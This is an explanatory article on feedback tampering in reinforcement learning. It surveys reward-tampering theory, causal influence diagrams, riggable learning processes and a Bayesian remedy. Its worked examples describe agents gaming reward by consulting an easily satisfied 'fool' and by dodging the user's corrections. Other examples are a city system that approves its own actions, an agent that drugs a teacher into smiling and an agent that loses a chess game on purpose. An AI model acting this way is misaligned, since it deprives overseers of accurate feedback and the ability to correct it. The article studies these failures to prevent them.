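# Three Remedies for Feedback Tampering: Bayesian Reasoning, Counterfactual Reasoning and Corrigibility

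## How an agent can tamper with the feedback that trains it

Reinforcement learning trains software agents to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent takes an action that changes the state of its surroundings, and a program called the reward function assigns the new state a number, which is the reward. Over many steps the agent learns which actions lead to a high total. The reward function for chess is easy to write because the rules determine who has won. For most other tasks nobody knows how to write it well, so engineers often train the reward function too, using the judgements of the people who use the system. An agent that acts in the same world as these people can sometimes raise its reward more easily by influencing their judgements than by doing the task, a problem researchers call feedback tampering.

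*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) sets out a theory of the problem. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter wrote the first version in 2019. The 2021 revision, written with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, differs a good deal from it, is shorter and renames several of the agents. In both versions, they look for changes to the agent's objective that would leave it nothing to gain from tampering. The 2019 version explains that a designer can isolate or encrypt the reward function, but a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

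### Why the reward function keeps learning

The 2019 version uses an elevator to show how hard it is to write a reward function. People hate waiting for elevators, so a designer might reward the controller for keeping total waiting time low. The best elevator by that measure picks people up as fast as it can and never drops them off. If the designer adds travel time to the formula, the elevator serves the lower floors well but leaves people on the upper floors waiting at busy times. The elevator behaves sensibly only when the designer squares the times, so that one very long wait counts for more than several short ones.

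That took three attempts, even though the machine only goes up and down. With a harder task, the designer cannot expect to find all the mistakes before the agent starts work, so it helps if the user can keep fixing them afterwards, which online reward modelling allows. A reward model is a program that turns human feedback into the reward function the agent maximises, and "online" means that the feedback keeps arriving while the agent operates. The feedback can be demonstrations, spoken instructions, scores, or comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. If the agent falls into a degenerate habit that earns high reward, the user says so, and the reward model lowers the reward for that habit.

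An earlier report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), describes how this protection depends on how quickly the reward model learns. Suppose an agent has gained control of its own cameras and feeds the reward function pictures that make things look good. The user can still see the real situation and send feedback that it is bad. The reward model learns from that feedback, the reward drops, and the agent must either do something useful or find a new trick.

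Learning from human feedback fails when the agent gains control of the feedback, because the human then no longer guides the agent. The 2018 report describes a hypothetical city that hands its water, electricity, traffic and public funds to an AI system, which uses a web form to learn what the citizens want. While experimenting with a better form, the system discovers that it can submit any number of preferences of its own. It soon approves everything it does, including this self-approval, and the citizens' votes have little effect. In another case from the report, a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question, and the supervisor answers "paperclips". The answer is authentic, but it still teaches the reward model something wrong unless the model is good enough to account for the fact that the question allowed only one plausible reply.

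Everitt and Hutter consider some simple countermeasures in that report, and each has a drawback. A reward model that learns slowly is harder to manipulate, but it also responds slowly when the user reports a real problem. A short-sighted agent has less incentive to tamper when the benefit comes late, but it is worse at any task that requires planning. Richer feedback helps more. If the feedback is a single number for the present situation, the reward model essentially cannot distinguish a good situation from a bad one with corrupted feedback, since both produce the same numbers. Feedback about other situations, past or hypothetical, lets the model check one source against another. Even so, Everitt and Hutter think it plausible that many practical reward models would be corrupted by a long, systematic run of false data. The agent would lose reward at first and later gain more than it had lost.

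### Gaming, rewriting, faking

Feedback tampering has close relatives, and the borders matter because a remedy for one can leave another untouched.

In reward gaming, the agent scores well on a reward function that the designer wrote incorrectly, without tampering with its feedback. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported an example in 2016 from CoastRunners, a video game in which the player should win a boat race. The trained agent instead went round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats, while the scoring program worked as written.

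An agent can also rewrite the reward program, which many authors call wireheading. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves, and a capable player could in principle use it to set the score directly. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter model this with a small grid world based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words on the floor state some of the rules and the player can push them around. The user wants diamonds, but the grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so the plan with the highest reward is to push the reward word so that rocks earn reward, then collect rocks.

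In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information that goes into the reward program without changing the program itself. The standard hypothetical is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

In feedback tampering, the reward program can run as designed on true information about the world, but the judgements from which the reward model built the reward function are faulty. Feedback tampering is not always clearly distinct from input tampering. The 2019 version gives as an example of input tampering a real agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand so that it looked to a human observer as if it held the object. Under the 2018 report's classification, deceiving the observer corrupts the feedback, because the observer's verdict trains the reward model. The example fits both categories,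 depending on whether one considers the image the observer sees or the verdict the observer gives.

The classification of feedback tampering has also changed. In 2019, Everitt and Hutter gave it a separate section, with its own remedies, alongside reward function tampering and input tampering. In the 2021 version, Everitt and colleagues use only two categories and group feedback tampering with wireheading under reward function tampering, on the grounds that both influence the reward function in undesirable ways.

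The revision also defines tampering, because every useful agent influences its feedback and some of that influence is acceptable. A robot that cleans well, for example, gets praise for cleaning. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering from acceptable influence by what the user assumes. The user assumes, openly or tacitly, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that under them the reward function will come to match what the user wants. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the source code and the feedback alone. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking one of the conditions. In their example, the agent starts with a mistaken reward function, which the user corrects when the agent walks past, and the conditions forbid walking around the user. Dodging a correction is thus tampering, just as forging one is. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can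 therefore identify tampering from the dynamics of an environment alone. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the user assumed.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Whether an agent benefits from tampering depends on which parts of its situation can affect which others. Everitt's group represents these effects in a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows join decisions, chance events and rewards. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the notation with a program that recommends a calorie intake to keep its user fit. The recommendation is a decision node, drawn as a rectangle. The user's fitness is a utility node, whose value the program tries to maximize, drawn as an octagon in this paper and a diamond in later ones. The remaining nodes, the user's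 activity level and the step count on the user's fitness tracker, are chance nodes, usually drawn as circles.

Solid arrows represent causal influence. They run from the recommendation to fitness, from activity to fitness, and from activity to the step count. A dotted arrow from the step count to the recommendation means that the program knows the step count when it decides. No dotted arrow runs from activity to the recommendation, so the program has to estimate activity from the step count.

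The graph gives only structure, so any calculation also needs probabilities for every node except the decisions. The agent supplies the decisions by choosing a policy, a rule that determines what it does from what it knows. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

An instrumental goal is something the agent can bring about that in turn raises the reward it optimises. In a diagram, a chain of arrows must lead from a decision to that thing, and another from there to a utility node. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make this exact in *Agent Incentives* for diagrams with one decision. They say the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, changing X to the value it would have had under some other decision, and leaving everything else as it was, would change the expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows such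 an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. In the diagram, one path leads directly from posts to clicks, and another leads from posts to the user's opinions and then to clicks, so the system could have an incentive to change those opinions. For instance, if emotional users are easier to predict, the system might get more clicks by making the user emotional. The proposed fix is to reward the system for predicted clicks instead, which a separately trained model computes from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then earns the system nothing, as long as the predictions reflect those original preferences and not the effects of earlier posts.

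Paths that reach the reward only through the agent's own later actions are an exception. For example, a nurse who cares only about a patient's recovery takes the patient's temperature, then chooses a medicine. The reading affects recovery only through the nurse's choice. A better thermometer would help, but holding the thermometer against a radiator would achieve nothing, since the nurse could already give any of the medicines. If the nurse were instead paid according to the reading, an arrow would run directly from the reading to the reward, and the radiator would become useful. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, if every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent can have a reason to make the node more informative but no other reason to influence it. This holds only as long as the later action serves the same objective as the earlier one. If a different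 reward function governs the later action, the agent may have a reason to control that action.

Under these rules, a missing path proves that an incentive is absent, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, but Y's probabilities may be the same for every value of X. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward gains nothing by changing that function, even though the diagram still contains a path from the agent's actions through the reward function.

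When a diagram shows no incentive to tamper, that conclusion depends on the arrows the analyst left out, and each omission is an assumption about the world. The conclusion also covers only tampering as a means to reward, not tampering as a side effect. The 2018 report makes a related distinction between an agent that corrupts feedback because the corrupted feedback brings more reward and an agent that corrupts it while pursuing something else. Removing the incentive to corrupt feedback does not prevent this second kind of corruption, which Everitt and Hutter consider dangerous mainly when the corrupted feedback teaches the reward model to favour the behaviour that corrupted it. A diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, or whether a particular agent is capable enough to act on it.

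For an agent with a reward model, the diagram has a state S, an item of feedback D and a reward R at each time step, and an action A between consecutive steps. Another node represents the user's reward function (what the user actually wants), which the agent cannot observe. This node has arrows to the feedback but none to the reward, so what the user wants can affect the reward only through the feedback. The state also has an arrow to the feedback, because what people say depends on the situation in which they are asked.

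Two kinds of path now lead from the first action to the rewards. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents doing something in the world that the reward function values, which is how the user wants the agent to earn its reward. The path A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₃ represents bringing about a situation that produces feedback which increases the agent's reward one step later. No action of the agent lies between D₂ and R₃, so the exception for information does not apply, and the agent may have an incentive to control the feedback.

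### The expert and the fool

Showing that it can have one requires filling in the probabilities, which the 2019 version does in an appendix, using an example small enough to work out by hand.

The user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability at the outset. An agent can ask an expert what the user wants, ask a fool, collect a rock, or try for a diamond. The expert always tells the truth, and the fool always says "rock". Collecting a rock always succeeds, while trying for a diamond succeeds 25% of the time and otherwise yields nothing. The reward at each step is 1 if the agent has just gathered what the latest feedback named, and 0 otherwise, including when it asks a question.

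The episode has three time steps with two actions between them, and the agent starts beside the expert. Suppose the user wants diamonds. The expert has therefore said "diamond", and the first reward is 0.

If the agent tries for a diamond both times, it receives no further feedback, so the latest feedback remains "diamond". Each attempt has an expected reward of 0.25, and the total is 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the agent asks the fool first, it earns nothing at that step, but the latest feedback becomes "rock". It then collects a rock, which always succeeds, and the total is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises expected reward, so it asks the fool.

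No other plan does as well, as the same rules show for the main alternatives:

| First action | Second action | Expected reward, step 2 | Expected reward, step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the fool | Collect a rock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Try for a diamond | Try for a diamond | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ask the expert again | Try for a diamond | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Try for a diamond | Ask the fool | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
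| Collect a rock | Collect a rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user wanted diamonds and gets a rock from the first plan in the table, whereas the second would have produced half a diamond on average. The agent only chose to ask the person whose answer is easiest to satisfy, and did so without breaking into anything or lying to anybody.

A longer episode gives the agent more reason to tamper. If it has n actions instead of two, trying for diamonds throughout earns n/4 on average, while visiting the fool once and then going only for rocks earns n − 1. With one action, the visit earns 0 against 0.25 for trying for a diamond. With two, the visit already earns more, and with ten it earns 9 against 2.5. If an attempt at a diamond succeeds with probability p, tampering earns more once n is greater than 1/(1 − p), so making the real task easier only raises the number of actions at which this happens. Even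 at a success rate of 90%, an agent with more than ten actions left does better by visiting the fool. This agrees with the 2018 report's remark that short-sighted agents are likely to be safer.

The reward model in this example has an obvious flaw, which is that it follows the most recent feedback no matter who gave it. One of the three remedies addresses this flaw. A sensible engineer would have made the model ignore the fool, but that assumes the engineer knows which sources are unreliable. In a real system, unreliable feedback might come from a tired rater, a leading question or a compromised web form, and the agent will search for plans that score well under whatever rule the reward model uses to weigh its sources. The example is also harsher than real life because the agent receives feedback only when it asks for it, so the expert can't step in once the rocks start to pile up.

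### Correction, and three remedies

The feedback channel exists so that the user can step in. In a correction, the user deliberately changes the agent's reward function because the current one is wrong. If an agent could resist the fool only by ignoring everyone, including the expert, it would lose the advantage of learning from feedback.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lends itself to correction, a term that the 2019 version takes from a paper of 2015 by Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. In that version Everitt and colleagues divide the property into three parts:

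- Tolerance means that the agent has no incentive to prevent a correction.
- Maintenance means that it has an incentive to keep the correction channel working, for example by preserving the user's ability to give feedback.
- Temperance means that it has an incentive to avoid acts that are hard to reverse and to which the user may later object, such as committing early to a strategy it cannot undo, or building further agents that do not accept correction.

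An agent with tolerance alone is weakly corrigible, while strong corrigibility requires all three. A weakly corrigible agent will not cut the line to the expert, but if the line fails by accident, the agent has no reason to repair it and may finish something irreversible before someone else fixes the line.

Tampering and incorrigibility overlap, but an agent can be incorrigible without tampering. An agent that avoids the expert to keep a mistaken reward function is tampering, by the 2021 definition, and also lacks tolerance. An agent that never tampers with its feedback may still act so fast that the user's correction comes too late, or be so confident in what it has already inferred that the correction changes nothing.

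Each of the three remedies removes the ordinary agent's reason to visit the fool by changing what the agent optimises. With Bayesian reasoning, the agent treats the user's reward function as an unknown fact about the world and uses feedback only as evidence about it, updating by Bayes' rule. With counterfactual reasoning, the agent judges its actual behaviour by the feedback it would have received if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead. Under the third remedy, the agent plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, so it ignores any future change to that function.

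The third kind of agent is TI-ignoring, or "TI-unaware" in the 2019 version. TI stands for time-inconsistency, the reversal of plans that occurs when an agent's reward function changes partway through. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to resist such a change, so this remedy can be called "corrigibility". Corrigibility is also the standard for judging all three remedies, and a TI-ignoring agent is corrigible only in the weak sense.

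## When a learning process is beyond the agent's influence

Bayesian and counterfactual reasoning both aim to have the agent learn its reward function from something its own actions cannot change. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) stated this aim as a mathematical condition, along with a closely related but weaker one. Their agent has only one life, in which it learns and maximises its reward function at the same time.

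### Two conditions on learning

The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this until it has done so n times. The record of everything that happened is a complete history, hₙ. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. A learning process, ρ, assigns a probability to every reward function, given the complete history:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

The definition has no other requirements, so it also covers processes that few people would call learning. For example, an agent that writes down its own reward function has a learning process in this sense, as Armstrong notes in *Learning and manipulating learning*, his summary of the paper.

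The agent is also unsure which environment, μ, it is in. An environment gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The agent starts with a prior, ξ, over the possible environments.

The paper's running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function, B, gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function, D, gives 1. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's.

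A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift its expected result. Write E(hₙ) for the average of the candidate reward functions after history hₙ, weighted by the probabilities that ρ gives them. The process is unriggable for the prior ξ if, starting from any partial history hₘ, the sum over complete histories

Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · E(hₙ)

is the same for every policy π. Armstrong traces the condition to the conservation of expected evidence: before making an observation, an agent should expect its later beliefs to average out at its present ones.

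A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function from the environment alone, such that for every R and every hₙ

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

where the sum runs over environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

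Whether the child's rule meets these conditions depends on the prior:

| Prior | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, 1/2 each | ½B + ½D | ½B + ½D | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, 1/4 each | ½B + ½D | ½B + ½D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | B | D | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals which world the child is in. If the child is certain it is in BD, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. If all four environments are equally likely, asking either parent gives the same expected result, but no rule η can produce the child's conclusions. When the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of B while BB and BD both remain possible, so η would have to assign B to BD. But when the father says "doctor", the child becomes certain of D while DD and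 BD both remain possible, so η would also have to assign D to BD.

The reward model that follows the latest feedback from the expert or the fool is riggable, because the agent can change its result from diamonds to rocks by visiting the fool.

### What a badly built learning process leads the agent to do

If a learning process is riggable, the agent has a reason to steer it towards whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy. Rohin Shah gives an example in issue 100 of the Alignment Newsletter. A robot infers that Alice likes apples if she eats an apple, and bananas if she eats a banana. Apples are easier for it to grip, so it learns to throw the bananas away, and when Alice then eats an apple, the only fruit left, it concludes that she likes apples. Shah points out that this can happen even if Alice's preferences are unambiguous, because an imperfect update rule is enough.

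Armstrong and colleagues found other failures in a small grid world that included the parents. Money is one step from the start and gives a reward of 10 under B. A stethoscope is one step in the opposite direction and gives a reward of 1 under D. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is one square from the start, and the mother is two squares away. Until the agent asks a parent, it uses an equal mixture of B and D. The researchers trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They compared the ordinary agent with one whose reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked. The agent can't influence this second learning process, which the researchers treated as correct.

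| What the agent believes at the start | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

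In the first case, the agent can already predict the mother's answer, but its reward function changes only when it hears her, so it takes five turns on a trip that could have taken one. In the second case, it avoids learning. Hearing "doctor" would leave it with a reward function that gives at most 1, whereas if it doesn't ask, the money still counts for half of 10. In the third case, the process is unriggable, but the agent consults the father because he is nearer. The parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent scores −0.3 by the mother's standard.

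The agent may even choose a policy that is worse than another under every reward function it is considering. An example is the child who is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", with an added penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function applies.

| Action | Reward under B | Reward under D | Reward function learned | Reward the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
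| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both B and D. The agent still asks the mother, because it compares 9 under one reward function with 1 under the other. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Shah illustrates it with a student who spends the day persuading a teacher to extend a deadline, even though, for any fixed deadline, she would have done better to start the project.

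### How the two conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Under an uninfluenceable process, the agent's beliefs about its reward function are beliefs about the environment, which it updates by Bayes' rule. The average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one, therefore equals its present belief. This holds for any experiment the agent chooses, so the average doesn't depend on its policy and equals Σ P(μ | hₘ, ξ) · P(R | η, μ).

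The converse, that every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, holds only if one may enlarge the set of environments. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with a new set of environments and a new prior. The construction preserves the probabilities of the agent's observations and the expected reward function after each history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough for this. A match could fail only if two policies had different expected results, which cannot happen in an unriggable process. There are usually more deterministic environments than histories, which leaves plenty of freedom in choosing η.

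In the example where the child faces four equally likely environments, one suitable η assigns (3/2)B − ½D to BB, (3/2)D − ½B to DD, and ½B + ½D to the other two. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and their reward functions average to B, although no parent holds the opinion (3/2)B − ½D. In a variant where the child sees both parents' written answers after choosing whose to follow, the construction needs twelve more environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

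The theorem is therefore weaker as a safety result than it sounds. Because the two processes have the same expectations, they lead to the same optimal behaviour, and an agent that consulted the nearer parent before the conversion still does so afterwards. To get a good agent, the designer needs η to pick out a fact that someone cares about, and the theorem does not provide such a fact.

Armstrong returned to this relationship in 2021. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* replaces the odd reward functions with a ghost that has its own view of the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but the answers now have a single cause that the child cannot affect.

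The two stories differ once the child learns something extra, such as reading in the mother's diary that she favours banking. If the parents have independent opinions, asking her now gives "banker" for certain while asking the father still gives even odds, so the process has become riggable. If a ghost determines both answers, reading the ghost's diary changes what the child expects from both parents equally. Armstrong concludes that a process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable as the agent gains information. A capable agent is likely to gain information, so a balance of probabilities is poor protection against rigging.

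If a learning process is unriggable, the policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning that no other policy gets more reward under every candidate reward function. The expected reward function is the same under every policy, so a policy that did better under every candidate would also do better in expectation.

If a process is riggable, one can always replace its candidate reward functions with others, preserving their weighted averages, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Suppose actions a and b lead on average to different reward functions. One can choose replacements so that a scores 1 less than b under every candidate, but a scores 1 under the function it leads to and b scores 0 under the function it leads to. The agent then chooses a, even though b scores higher under every candidate. Such replacements may be artificial, so the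 result does not show how often this behaviour would occur in practice.

### The coin that replaces the human's choice

The difference between an unriggable and an uninfluenceable learning process matters most when a human has yet to decide something. Suppose a person will later tell a household robot either to tidy or to cook, and each is equally likely. The robot can wait for the decision, or it can flip a coin now and take the result as its reward function. Armstrong's *Uninfluenceable learning agents* formalises this case with one action that waits for a human to confirm the reward function and another that randomises it. If the learning process accepts both the person's decision and the coin flip, the expected reward function is half tidying and half cooking whatever the robot does, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the robot can replace the person's decision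 with a coin flip. A process that learns only from the human is uninfluenceable.

The robot gains time by flipping the coin. Suppose it has ten hours to work and the person will decide after two. If the robot starts one of the chores while it waits and switches if necessary, it can expect one useful hour from the first two and eight from the rest, for a total of nine. If it flips the coin, it knows its reward function immediately and counts all ten hours as useful. But on average, only five of those hours go to the chore the person would have chosen.

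*Pitfalls* also gives a chess example. A coin toss determines whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

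### The same idea in causal influence diagrams

Both examples are harder to express in the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) showed how to translate between the two approaches. Armstrong's group keeps each observation whole, whereas the diagrams separate the state from the feedback. Armstrong extends his group's reward functions and learning process to unfinished histories. The learning process ρ then corresponds to the diagrams' rule for deriving a reward function from feedback, and the environment μ corresponds to the diagrams' environment together with the node for the user's reward function.

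The translation shows that the node's name contributes little. The agent knows the node only through the probabilities the designer attached to it, so to the agent the node is another hidden part of the environment. Labelling the node "what the user wants" does not correct those probabilities if they are wrong.

The two approaches are most similar when the process is uninfluenceable. The environment and η together then play the same role as the environment and the user's reward function in the diagrams, although the individual parts do not match one to one. *Pitfalls* classifies both the Bayesian and the counterfactual designs of the 2019 paper as uninfluenceable, and describes riggability as similar to an incentive for feedback tampering.

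In a reply to Armstrong, Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, guessed that unriggability resembles a zero average treatment effect in statistics, and uninfluenceability a zero individual treatment effect. A drug has no average effect if its benefits and harms cancel out across patients, but it has no individual effect only if it changes nothing for any patient. The parents example fits this well if the treatment is asking the father instead of the mother. When the four environments are equally likely, the switch changes the result in BD and DB in opposite directions, so the average effect is zero. If the parents always agree, the switch changes nothing in any environment.

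A diagram cannot show that effects cancel out on average, because its arrows carry no probabilities. The robot's coin flip affects its reward function, so the diagram has an arrow from the action to the reward function even though the average effect is zero. A diagram with no path from the action to the reward function therefore rules out both the coin flip and steering.

### What the standard leaves open

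An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. In an earlier post, *Reward function learning*, Armstrong gives three examples that meet the definition: a process that never learns, one that finds out what an adult wants and then aims for the opposite, and one that takes instructions from an infant who answers at random. He also warns that processes involving human feedback are generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the human, and he suggests that a little rigging might be worth accepting in return for other advantages.

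*Pitfalls* ends with the related problem that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. To prevent this, the designers would have to define much of the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with the reason for learning a reward function online, which was that designers do not expect to get everything right beforehand.

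The standard also assumes there is a fact to learn. In the comments under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one reader argued that people's preferences about the long-term future do not exist in enough detail at the start and take shape only through reflection. Another replied that such values are already implicit in the algorithm the brain runs. If the first reader is right, η has nothing to refer to for the most ambitious goals, though it might still work for narrower questions, such as whether a person wants dinner now.

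The standard also does not protect the human from the agent. A critical comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose reward function measures how much its teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this function, so the learning process is unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. The commenter thinks a useful condition would have to model the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, as some of Everitt's diagrams do.

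Even when the process tracks the right fact, the agent controls how quickly it learns that fact. Armstrong's summary gives the example of a coin toss that determines the reward function, where the agent can choose whether to look at the coin. The expected result is half and half either way, but looking reduces the variance from 1/4 to 0. Knowing the reward function sooner usually lets the agent get more reward, so it has a reason to hurry, and neither condition limits how it does so. If the right career is whatever the mother would say, an agent that breaks into her desk to read her diary has not influenced the answer, and it can start work sooner than an agent that waits to ask her.

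## Bayesian reasoning: inferring what the user wants as a fact about the world

Under the Bayesian remedy, the agent's goal is always to satisfy the user's reward function, and feedback does not change this goal. When the fool says "rock", the agent gets new evidence about what the user wants, but the same outcomes still count as success.

The idea has two main sources. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to work it out from what the human does. *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Everitt's doctoral thesis, develops a similar design called the "integrated Bayesian reward predictor". Everitt and colleagues call both designs direct learning and present them as one way to make a learning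 process uninfluenceable.

### The algorithm

The designer supplies two sets of probabilities. The prior, P(θ), gives the probability that the user's reward function is θ, before any feedback arrives. The likelihood, P(d | θ, s), gives the probability of receiving feedback d in situation s if the user's reward function is θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, which is the agent's belief after the feedback:

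P(θ | d, s) = P(θ) · P(d | θ, s) / P(d | s)

The denominator is the overall probability of that feedback in that situation, averaged over every θ the agent considers possible.

In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the prior is one half for each object, and the likelihood matches how the expert and the fool really answer.

To choose an action, the agent examines each policy it could follow:

1. It simulates the futures to which the policy might lead, including the feedback it would receive along the way.
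2. For each simulated future, it uses Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe about θ by the end.
3. It scores every state in that future by the reward the user would assign, averaged over θ with that belief as the weights.
4. It averages the total scores over the simulated futures, weighted by their probabilities.

The agent then follows the policy with the highest average.

Everitt and colleagues warn against a shortcut in the second step, where the agent forms a belief from the feedback it already has and scores every simulated future using that belief. This produces a TI-ignoring agent, because the agent plans as if it will never learn anything more.

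A variant of the example shows the difference. Suppose the agent has n actions and starts beside the fool, so it still gives rocks and diamonds a probability of one half each. If it collects only rocks, it expects n/2. If it uses its first action to ask the expert, it learns what to collect, and each remaining action is worth 1 if the answer is "rock" and 0.25 if the answer is "diamond". This plan has an expected value of 0.625 × (n − 1), which exceeds n/2 when n is greater than 5. With ten actions, the Bayesian agent asks the expert and expects 5.625. The agent with the shortcut assigns no value to asking, so it collects ten rocks and expects 5.

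Planning for future learning can also prevent bad behavior before anyone has to correct it. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that has figured out that people object to stealing, though its reward predictor has not yet received any feedback about it. If the agent scores its plans with its current reward predictor, it will probably steal until it is corrected, whereas if it scores them with the feedback it expects, it may never steal at all.

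### Why the agent cannot plan to shift its own belief

The Bayesian agent can expect to learn something, but it cannot expect to learn it in a chosen direction. Suppose it is considering an action that leads to situation s. It does not know what feedback it will receive there, so it averages the possible posteriors, weighting each by the probability of the feedback that would produce it:

Σ P(d | s) · P(θ | d, s) = Σ P(θ) · P(d | θ, s) = P(θ)

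Both sums run over every possible piece of feedback d. Substituting Bayes' rule and cancelling P(d | s) gives the first equality. The second holds because, for any given θ, the probabilities of all possible d sum to 1. The result does not depend on the situation s, so it holds whomever the agent visits.

For example, an agent that gives diamonds a probability of one half expects the expert to move that figure to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still one half. The fool doesn't move it at all, since "rock" is equally probable under both hypotheses. Everitt and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent learns nothing from an event it already knew would happen. The system in their hypothetical city fills in the citizens' web form itself, so it knows in advance what the form will contain. If it reasons correctly, it therefore learns nothing about the citizens from its own votes.

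The same reasoning rules out the ordinary agent's best plan in the worked example. The expert has said "diamond", so the posterior probability that the user wants diamonds is 1, and it stays at 1 whatever the fool says. A rock is worth something only if the user wants rocks, which now has probability 0, so asking the fool and then taking a rock is worth 0 to the Bayesian agent, though it earned the ordinary agent 1. Two attempts at a diamond are still worth 0.5, so the Bayesian agent tries for a diamond.

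The result also means that feedback can raise the agent's expected reward only by helping it choose between plans, as when the answer "diamond" stops it from collecting rocks. If the agent fixes a plan in advance and ignores all further feedback, the plan's expected reward is the average of its reward under each θ, weighted by the agent's belief in that θ. No visit to anyone changes those weights on average, so the agent can't expect a visit to raise a fixed plan's expected reward.

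### The incentive that remains

Everitt and colleagues express this in a causal influence diagram in which arrows run from the user's reward function to the feedback and also directly to the rewards. Their argument needs three assumptions, each of which excludes certain arrows:

- The feedback is private to the agent, so no arrow runs from the feedback to a state of the world. Feedback can change the world only through what the agent does in response.
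- The feedback is uninformative about state transitions, so no arrow runs from the user's reward function to a state. Knowing what the user wants does not help the agent predict what will happen next.
- Rewards do not depend on the feedback, so no arrow runs from the feedback to a reward.

If the feedback is private and the rewards do not depend on it, every path from the feedback to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. Like the nurse with the thermometer, the agent then has no reason to influence the feedback except to make it more informative. If the feedback is also uninformative about state transitions, it can inform the agent only about the user's reward function.

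These assumptions can fail in ordinary situations. If a delivery robot's ratings appear on a public website, they affect how much work it gets, so the robot has a reason to seek good ratings regardless of what it learns from them. The assumption about state transitions fails when users act on their own wishes. For example, a person who wants diamonds may also fetch some. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) use this dependence in *Preferences implicit in the state of the world*, where a robot infers what people want from the state in which it finds their surroundings. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not hold fully in many settings and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

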